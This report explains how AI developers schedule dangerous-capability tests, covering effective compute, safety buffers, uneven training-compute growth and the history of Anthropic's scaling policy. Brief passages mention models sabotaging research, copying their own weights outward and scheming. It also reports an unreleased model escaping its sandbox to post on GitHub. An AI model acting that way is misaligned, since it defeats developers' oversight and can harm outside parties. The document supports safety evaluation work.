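# How often to test AI models for dangerous capabilities when training compute grows in uneven steps

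## Evaluation schedules, effective compute and safety buffers

An evaluation cadence is the rule that sets when an AI developer must next test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into computer networks without human direction. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published such rules in longer documents on how they mean to handle severe risks. Some rules base the timing on the computing power used in training, and others on the calendar, stages of development, or signs that a model has improved. All of these rules are meant to ensure that a developer learns a model is approaching dangerous capabilities while there is still time to act.

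### Staged safety frameworks

The longer documents go by various names, and this report calls them all "staged safety frameworks." The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and was called ARC Evals when it proposed the idea. Under the scheme in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep building or releasing stronger models without better protections.

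Such a framework starts from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tests its Claude models to see how far below that level they are. Once it can no longer show that a model is safely below the threshold, it must apply specified safeguards. Its security must be strong enough to keep criminal groups and most other attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief with enough hardware could use to run a copy). Its defences against misuse must also hold up under persistent attack.

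People don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is to support this scheme. METR argued that people who want a moratorium and people who find such worries premature could both accept it, since development stops if the tests find dangerous abilities and continues if they don't. METR's condition was that the tests be accurate enough, but they must also be on time. If a perfect test is run two months late, a dangerous model will already have been on the company's servers for two months when it is detected.

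METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave some rule for when or how often to test, and eight set conditions for halting development. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

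### Why developers test at intervals

Developers can run quick automated checks, such as a set of coding or biology questions, almost continuously, but they cannot run a full assessment (the complete set of dangerous-capability tests) that often.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, staff map out who might misuse the model and how. They test a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that someone who stole the model could recover. They also give it the tools, expert prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that a realistic attacker could manage. They then check that a poor score reflects the model's ability and not a faulty test, and forecast how much the results will rise before the next round of testing. Ideally, Anthropic wanted to finish this work and make the resulting decision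 within about a month.

Testing seems hard to shorten much. Showing that a model lacks an ability is difficult, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and slight changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. Testing a model partway through training takes extra effort, since the developer may have to fine-tune the unfinished model before its scores are meaningful.

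Developers test a model at intervals, and it may cross a capability threshold unnoticed between tests as they train it further or connect it to new tools. A rule that requires testing only before public release can leave a very long gap, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes dangers that can arise without a release. Someone can steal the weights, or an employee can misuse the model. The model itself may also pursue unintended goals while working inside the company, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. A company can stop using a model internally, but the model remains worth stealing after training has stopped.

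Harm before release is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI stated that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. METR had asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities, at a minimum, before widespread internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly recommends that safety policies explicitly cover internal use and include prior tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

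### Effective compute

Developers need a way to measure how much a model has changed since its last test. They usually start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. More compute generally produces a more capable model, but so do better methods, which a count of operations doesn't capture.

Effective compute accounts for improvements in method. Heim and Koessler define it by how much more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without those improvements. It is always relative to an earlier model, called the baseline model, and to a measure of performance. Anthropic's 2025 policy states the same idea as a multiple. A K-fold increase in effective compute is an improvement as large as the developer would get by training the baseline model with K times the compute.

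Suppose the baseline took 10²⁵ operations. Its successor takes 3 × 10²⁵, and in the meantime researchers have found methods that reach the same performance with a third of the operations. Each operation now does the work of three old ones. To match the successor with the old methods would take

3 × 3 × 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

so effective compute has grown 9-fold, although the computers did only three times as much work. Anthropic's 2026 policy has these same two factors in a footnote, as an example of baseline progress over a year. The growth compounds: two such years in a row make 81-fold. The arithmetic is a good deal easier than the measurement, since researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use.

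### The safety buffer

If tests detect a dangerous capability only when a model crosses the threshold, the developer already has a model that it may not be able to protect. Developers therefore make the tests easier than the real danger, so that a model passes them some way below the threshold. Passing is a warning sign, because it means the model can do the worrying task. The distance between the point where a model passes and the threshold is the safety buffer, which can conveniently be expressed as a multiple of effective compute, B. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, has this kind of buffer. The company aimed for tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within sixfold of the threshold in effective compute, or within three months of fine-tuning progress.

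Write C for the effective compute of the model under test, and T for the effective compute at which later models of the same line would reach the threshold. By design, a model passes the test once it gets to T/B. If the model at C fails, then C is below T/B, which is the same as

T > B × C.

With B = 6, a negative result supports but does not prove the claim that effective compute can grow sixfold before a model reaches the dangerous level. T is an idealisation, since dangerous ability need not appear at a single point on a compute scale. A negative result may also mean that the tester failed to draw out an ability the model has, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody can yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

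The inequality puts a condition on the schedule: the next result must arrive before the model reaches B × C. Beyond that point the model may well be harmless, but the old test no longer gives any reason to think so. Note that the deadline applies to the result. Starting the test in time isn't enough. Say that testing begins when effective compute has grown by a multiple M, and takes t months while training continues at a growth factor of g a year. When the result comes in, the model stands at M × g^(t/12) times C, so the developer needs

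M × g^(t/12) < B.

Anthropic chose M = 4 and B = 6 in 2023, expressly so that training could continue during the tests. These values let effective compute grow by a factor of 1.5 during testing. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 during a month of testing, so the model is at 4.8 times C when the results arrive, still inside the buffer. If testing took longer than about 2.2 months, the model would exceed the buffer.

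A very large B would let a developer test rarely, but the tests would trigger warnings long before there was much danger. At the same 9-fold rate, a buffer of 6 gives nearly ten months' warning, and a buffer of 100 gives a little over two years. With such an early warning, the developer would have to put expensive safeguards on a model that didn't need them, or get used to explaining away its own test results. METR raised this concern in 2023 and was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early signs of dangerous capabilities without constant false alarms.

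### Four kinds of trigger

Developers decide when to test next in four ways, which they often combine. The first is a compute trigger, which requires a test once effective compute has grown by a set multiple since the last one. This multiple is the M in the inequality above. Of the four methods, a compute trigger corresponds most directly to the safety buffer, because both are expressed as multiples of effective compute.

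A time trigger requires testing or reporting after a set number of months. It is mainly used to catch improvements that a pretraining measure misses, especially those from post-training. Post-training is everything that follows the initial pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. In 2025, Anthropic measured them in calendar time because it had no better metric. In the passage that METR reproduces, the South Korean internet company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

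Checkpoint testing is instead scheduled by stage of development. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, which the developer can test while the run continues. Microsoft's framework calls for a preliminary assessment during pretraining, when pretraining ends and before deployment, as well as every six months.

With a capability-change trigger, the developer runs quick automated checks often and moves to full testing only when the results suggest that the model is materially more capable. For example, Magic, a company that builds coding models, committed to adopting a full system of dangerous-capability tests before much further development if a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. If the quick checks miss a change, however, no full assessment follows.

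### Converting multiples into months

While growth is smooth, it hardly matters which of these a developer picks. If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, a compute trigger set at M fires every

12 × ln M / ln g months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Taking g = 9 again, purely as an illustrative rate:

| Growth since the last test | Months between tests |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.8 |
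| 4-fold | 7.6 |
| 6-fold | 9.8 |

At this rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 3 in six. A developer with a sixfold buffer could therefore test every six months and still have a factor of 2 left to cover the testing itself. If it also finished a new model every six months, testing each finished model would produce the same schedule. So would waiting for a set rise in scores on the quick checks, provided that those scores climb steadily with effective compute. Anyone who knows the growth rate can convert one rule into another, but the results depend on that rate. At 4-fold growth a year, the intervals in the table stretch to 6, 12 and 15.5 months.

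All of this assumes that g is constant, but the increase in compute from one model to the next may be tiny or very large. Suppose that one run uses 30 times as much effective compute as the last and that the next ten releases are small updates. A six-month schedule, which allows for threefold growth between tests when g is constant, could now allow thirtyfold growth, far outside a sixfold buffer. It would then require repeated tests of models that have barely changed. A fourfold compute trigger has the opposite weakness. It requires a test in the middle of the big run, perhaps before the staff have finished the previous assessment, and may then require none for the ten updates, even if post-training has given one of them a new ability since the last full assessment.

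## How unevenly training compute has grown from model to model

Averaged over the industry, training compute grows at a fairly steady rate. According to *Trends in AI*, which the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate. Growth is much less even for individual developers. OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much compute for GPT-4 in 2023 as for GPT-3 in 2020, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*. That averages about 5-fold a year, but the increase wasn't spread evenly over those years.

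### Estimates for individual models

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. When possible, Epoch AI calculates the figure from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or from the sizes of the model and its training data. Otherwise, it infers compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The estimates below are Epoch's unless the last column gives another basis.

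| Model | Training compute (operations) | Ratio to the row above | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 2 × 10²³ | – | Implied by the ratio to GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 100 | Chips and training time; low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, or 1–5 × 10²⁶ | 3, or 5–23 | Low precision; the second range is a calculation from chips and days |
| GPT-5 | less than GPT-4.5 | below 1 | Very likely, but no figure |
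| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | – | Chips and training time; high precision |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 15 | Chips and training time; high precision |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 | Vague company statements; significant uncertainty |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | – | Benchmark scores; low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 | Benchmark scores; low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 | Anthropic's remarks on cost; 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
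| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 | Speculative; probably 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 10²⁷ | about 7 | Outsiders' guess from Anthropic's chip supply; other Claude models came between |

xAI's Grok models come closest to the pattern that makes scheduling hard, with a 15-fold step and then almost none. Steps can also go down. GPT-5 isn't the only case: Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is about a third of its estimate for the earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

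The size of the step to GPT-4.5 is unclear. Epoch AI's list of large models, which dates from about mid-2025, gives the model's training compute as 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's costs, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run achieved 35% of that, a plausible figure for pretraining, the low ends give about 1 × 10²⁶ operations and the high ends about 5 × 10²⁶. A rule requiring a test when raw compute reaches four times GPT-4's would therefore have required one under the second estimate but not the first. OpenAI knows how much compute it used, but outsiders trying to check whether a developer has kept to its testing schedule don't have that figure.

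Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are even less certain. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was nearly five times too high. A ratio of two such estimates combines both errors and, if they are independent, will typically be off by a factor of about 3. The estimated 2.3-fold increase from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore be anything from a slight decrease to a 7-fold increase.

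The ratio also depends on which model counts as the predecessor. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵). On Epoch's lower figure for GPT-4.5, compute less than doubled at each step but grew threefold overall. A compute trigger therefore has to measure growth from the last model that had a full assessment. If it measures from the last release, a developer can keep increasing compute in small steps indefinitely without reaching the trigger.

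### Room for a very large step

Developers have far more computing power than they put into any one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. A company that divides its compute this way can make its next training run several times larger just by moving chips from experiments.

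A developer may well have added chips since its last large training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Another hundredfold step after GPT-4 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that such a run needed at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000, and that tying up so many would have been "pretty irresponsible". By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s would have been about 12% of OpenAI's computing power. A steady average growth rate therefore gives little protection against a thirtyfold step, because a developer can add chips over time and then use many of them in a single run.

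### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. Epoch AI offers an explanation in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Nearly all of a language model's training compute used to go into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training used about a hundredth as much. Then, around September 2024, researchers found ways to use more reinforcement learning effectively, which led to reasoning models that learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer. For these models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute.

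Epoch gives the example of a hypothetical developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and Epoch thinks it applied the methods to a smaller model because doing so at GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long and used too much compute on experiments.

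Total compute grows little at first when developers scale up post-training from a small base. Suppose a model has 100 units of pretraining and 1 of post-training, and pretraining stays fixed. Ten times as much post-training raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, still less than double the original. The third raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times the previous total. If testing were triggered by a fourfold rise in total compute, only the third increase would trigger it. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, so all three increases could fit into a year. It also expected that pace to end within little more than a year, because post-training would by then be a large share of total compute.

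xAI's figures fit the early part of this pattern. As Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported in July 2025, the company said that it had used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI's estimate for the total hardly moved.

Some of the difference comes from whether one counts chip time or operations. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning at most 20%, perhaps much less. Two training stages that occupy the same chips for the same number of months can therefore differ several-fold in operations.

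The largest training runs seem to have started growing again in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Calculating the run's compute would also require its length and the efficiency of the chips. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's Mythos used about 10²⁷ operations, based on the company's overall compute supply, and expected that larger or better pretraining explained much of the improvement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which relays the guess, found no reliable estimates for recent models to check it against. A rough calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷, but it is also based on the chips a company could have used, not on evidence about the run. Neither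 estimate separates pretraining from reinforcement learning.

### Converting capability back into compute

Effective compute is meant to account for what the raw count leaves out, and researchers estimate it in two main ways. In the first, they train one series of small models with the old method and another with the new one. For each series, they fit a curve, called a scaling law, that shows how prediction error falls as compute rises. They then use the curves to calculate how much more compute the old method needs to reach the same error.

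The second starts from the benchmark scores of finished models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability C to training compute F by

C = k × ln F + b.

Here b is the quality of the methods, and k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. A capability increase of ΔC is then equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(ΔC/k). The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models within each family share a training recipe.

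GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With k at 0.168, the difference of 0.56 corresponds to a 28-fold increase in effective compute, even though GPT-5 took less raw compute than GPT-4.5. But k varied considerably between model families. The value from Llama 2 alone gives a 16-fold increase, and the value from Llama 3.1 gives a 106-fold increase. All three estimates exceed a fourfold trigger, but they vary too much for a developer to tell whether a smaller update had increased effective compute 3-fold or 5-fold.

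Estimates of how fast methods improve in general are about as uncertain. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). As reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it estimates that developers could reach the same performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate amounts to an improvement of a little under 3-fold a year. Ho and colleagues got about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

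If raw compute grows 5-fold a year, that last range means effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year. Testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute would then mean testing every seven months at the low end and every three months at the high end.

### Where the conversion breaks down

No single increase in pretraining compute matches the effect of reasoning training, because reasoning training helps much more with some tasks than with others. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which probably took less than 20% more compute to train. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1. The gains were similar in mathematics, but about a tenth of Epoch's benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and tests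 of creative writing showed little improvement. The difficulty for a testing schedule is knowing where dangerous abilities fall in this range. If reasoning helps a model plan a cyberattack as much as it helps with mathematics, an average over many benchmarks will understate how much better the model has become at planning one.

The multiple also depends on how long the model is allowed to think when someone uses it. Epoch compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 was 3.5 with reasoning training added. About half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the training and half from extended thinking, which made 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times longer. So the effective compute of a single set of weights varies with thinking time, and a user can change it after the last test without further training.

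Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. It can transfer much of the larger model's ability with very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. It is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation because including them would distort the relationship between compute and capability, but developers still have to test these models.

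Efficiency gains that depend on scale are harder to deal with, because they mean a better method isn't worth a fixed multiple of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed the known improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and found that together these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Then they trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy error target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

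Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Most of it came from the switch to Transformers and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs. A gain of only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale.

If these findings are right, growth in effective compute depends heavily on the baseline model. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rises 30-fold. A 30-fold larger Transformer run would then count as well over 100-fold growth in effective compute if the baseline is an LSTM, but only 30-fold if it is a recent Transformer. Developers compare with recent models, which keeps this distortion small. The greater danger is that a developer plans its tests around the modest gain a new method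 shows in small experiments, and the gain turns out to be much larger in a very large run.

The 2024 paper looked for improvements of this kind and judged them negligible. Epoch takes the new result seriously, but objects that its conclusions extend to 10²³ operations while the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷. It also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains that more easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs, and suggests that researchers may have developed methods for them because they expected compute to keep growing.

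The same paper includes a deliberately extreme model of the effect, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. As long as T is below A, capability rises with the square of compute, so a 30-fold larger run raises capability 900-fold. Nobody proposes this model as a forecast, but it shows that a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute could correspond to a much smaller buffer in raw compute, about 2.4-fold in this case.

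### The jumps that a compute count misses

Growth in raw compute can be compared with the improvement that came with it by using Ho and colleagues' capability scores. On these scores, the best available models improved by about 0.55 points a year.

| Step | Growth in training compute | Gain in capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 3-fold to 23-fold | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | probably under 1.2-fold | 0.51 |
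| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | little or none | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | less than 1-fold | 0.56 |

The reasoning models were scored with settings that allow lengthy reasoning, so training alone doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, a developer that tracked only raw compute would have reacted to the first step at most, and missed the other three, which include the two largest improvements.

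A raw count of training compute is good at catching large pretraining runs such as Grok-3's, and it can catch them early because developers have to set aside the chips before training starts. It will sometimes flag a model for little reason, since a model can use a great deal of compute without clearly beating its rivals, as Epoch says of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. It also misses improvements from distillation, better data, longer thinking and the first rounds of extra reinforcement learning.

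Effective compute can reflect these improvements, but only after someone has measured what the new model can do. By then, the compute trigger no longer gives advance warning and is effectively a capability-change trigger expressed in different units.

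## Anthropic's fourfold compute trigger, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied the company's testing schedule to fourfold increases in effective compute. Anthropic kept this trigger through three revisions, up to version 2.2 in May 2025, and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The October 2024 revision mattered most for testing. It doubled the interval of the time trigger that ran alongside the compute trigger, and dropped the numerical safety buffer that had justified the schedule.

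### The schedule in the first policy

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but wasn't reliable enough to add much risk. A model would count as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic didn't know how much more compute a model would need to reach ASL-3, and thought the next generation might reach it.

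Anthropic had to test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also had to test every three months, to catch improvements from sources such as fine-tuning and new tools.

To apply the compute rule, Anthropic planned to track how performance improved with scale, for example through cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A developer can check the loss at any point in a run with little computation. Once the loss has fallen to a level that would have taken the old methods four times the compute, a test is due. But the loss is a poor guide to what a model can do after someone has fine-tuned it or connected it to a web browser, and only the three-month rule covered those gains.

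Anthropic promised to fine-tune models before testing them partway through training, and relied on the safety buffer to cover whatever the fine-tuning missed. It also considered setting easier tasks for these models, whose abilities may not rise steadily during training.

The policy also specified how hard testers had to try. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous things either straight away or after extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic chose this rule with theft in mind, since someone who stole the weights could almost certainly train away the model's refusals for less than that. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to allow for up to $1 million of extra training. Because this limit grows with the training cost rather than with a thief's budget, a run thirty times as expensive would require them to allow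 for $30 million, which few thieves could pay.

### What had to happen after an alarm

If a model passed one of the warning tests, the next step depended on whether Anthropic was ready for an ASL-3 model. If it already had the required containment measures, which were mostly protections against theft of the weights, it had to make sure they were active and could then carry on training. If it didn't, it had to pause training and find out whether the alarm was justified. Anthropic planned for three outcomes:

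- The test was too cautious, and had raised the alarm more than sixfold below the threshold. Anthropic would then write new tests and update the policy before it resumed training.
- The model really was close to ASL-3. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
- The model had already passed the threshold during training. Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of security, would decide whether to delete them. It would then change the policy to prevent a repeat, perhaps by testing more often.

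If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, and that the model could pass the warning tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

A buffer much larger than six also counted as a fault, so Anthropic was aiming for a fairly precise number. If everything went to plan, it would train models that barely passed the warning tests, then pause while they were still slightly below the real threshold.

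### The choice of four

Anthropic didn't derive either the 4 or the 6. Other pairs, such as testing at every twofold increase in compute with a threefold buffer, would leave the same room for growth during the tests.

A smaller interval means more testing. In a footnote to its later policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for additional compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training (the last an informal guess). At that rate, effective compute doubles every 2.3 months and quadruples every 4.7. If a full assessment takes a month, testers would be busy more than 40% of the time with a twofold trigger and about 20% with a fourfold trigger.

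One early reader of the policy asked why Anthropic had chosen a factor of four, and worried that with very large models, many new capabilities could go undetected within a gap of that size. The reader would want to know what a model in a data centre could do if it had three times GPT-4's training compute.

Whether such a model is dangerous depends on the buffer. Suppose a model at effective compute C could not pass the warning tests. If the buffer is 6, a later model at 3C is less than halfway to the threshold, and testing it can safely wait. But if the tests are harder than Anthropic intended and the true buffer is only 2, the threshold could be anywhere above 2C. A model at 3C might then have exceeded it by half, and the compute trigger wouldn't require a test until 4C. Under the first policy, the three-month rule limited how long such a model could go untested.

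The reader's worry was reasonable, but a smaller testing interval was only one way to address it. Anthropic could also have shown that its tests gave warning a sixfold increase in compute before a model became dangerous. It suggested that for more dangerous models, at higher safety levels, it might test after every twofold rise in compute or adopt a more cautious buffer.

### A year under the first policy

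Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* reports that, under these rules, the company tested frontier models before release if they had reached four times the compute of the most recently tested model, and during training if they reached that threshold sooner. It also reports that the company re-tested its most capable model every three months.

In October 2024, Anthropic published the results of its first review of how well it had kept to the policy. Anthropic listed four shortfalls and judged that all had posed minimal risk.

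The one about timing was small. Anthropic had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month interval ran out. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says the company used the extra days to refine the tests. Even at 35-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by only about 3% in three days. The delay also exposed a flaw in the rule. A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the first policy seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the previous one. That is hard to promise when nobody knows how long a round will take.

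Another shortfall was in paperwork, since Anthropic had replaced its placeholder autonomy tests without amending the policy. The remaining two concerned the quality of the tests and are more worrying than the three-day delay.

Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model to do its best, such as letting it reason in writing before it answered (chain-of-thought prompting) or keeping the best of several attempts (best-of-N). Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated the model. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, didn't believe this. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he quoted the company's test report on Claude 3, in which the testers expected that they had substantially underestimated the model. A member of Anthropic's stress-testing team replied that the underestimate had been significant, but that the model was far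 enough below the thresholds for it not to matter. Stein-Perlman also thought it unlikely that better testing would have shown a model above a threshold.

The last shortfall was that in one area of risk, which Anthropic didn't name, the tests weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said it had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

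That reasoning is sound as long as each model is only a little better than the last, because testers can then watch the scores rise and act before they get too high. If the next model is thirty times larger, there are no intermediate models to watch unless the developer tests checkpoints. The sixfold buffer would have been most useful for a step that large, but Anthropic had found that it couldn't measure the buffer.

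### The October 2024 revision

Version 2.0 of the policy split testing into two steps. Anthropic would "routinely" run a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable than the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". Only models that met this standard needed the second step, a comprehensive assessment.

Anthropic considered a model "notably more capable" if it met either of two criteria. The first was a clear improvement on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. The second was that "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time.

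| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Fourfold rise, including mid-training | Fourfold rise since the last full assessment |
| Time trigger | Three months | Six months of accumulated post-training gains |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | No number; an argument that the model is far enough below the threshold, with informal forecasts |
| Effort in testing | Post-training worth up to 1% of training cost | Whatever a realistic attacker could manage |
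| Time to finish | Apparently within the three months | Ideally about a month after the trigger |

The wording on the baseline model prevents a developer from avoiding the trigger by scaling up in small steps. In a footnote, Anthropic compared a K-fold rise to "scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". It didn't say outright which model was the baseline, but the rest of the passage only makes sense if it was the last one to have had a full assessment. Three releases in a row that each raise effective compute 1.6-fold therefore raise it 4.1-fold in total, and the third needs a full assessment.

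The six-month rule is less clear on this point. If Anthropic fully assesses a small, cheap model five months after it last assessed its largest one, the text doesn't specify whether the six months restart for both models or only for the small one. The earlier practice of re-testing the most capable model every three months avoided this problem.

Anthropic also changed how it planned to measure effective compute. It now planned to track a model's progress, during pretraining, on a weighted mix of data relevant to the thresholds, such as coding and science. This mix is closer to the dangerous abilities than a general test of text prediction, but averaging can still hide a jump in one subject. If the mix has two equal parts, averaged on a logarithmic scale, and a new model improves by the equivalent of 10-fold in coding and 1.2-fold in science, the average is the square root of 12, or about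 3.5, and the model doesn't reach the fourfold trigger. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another metric.

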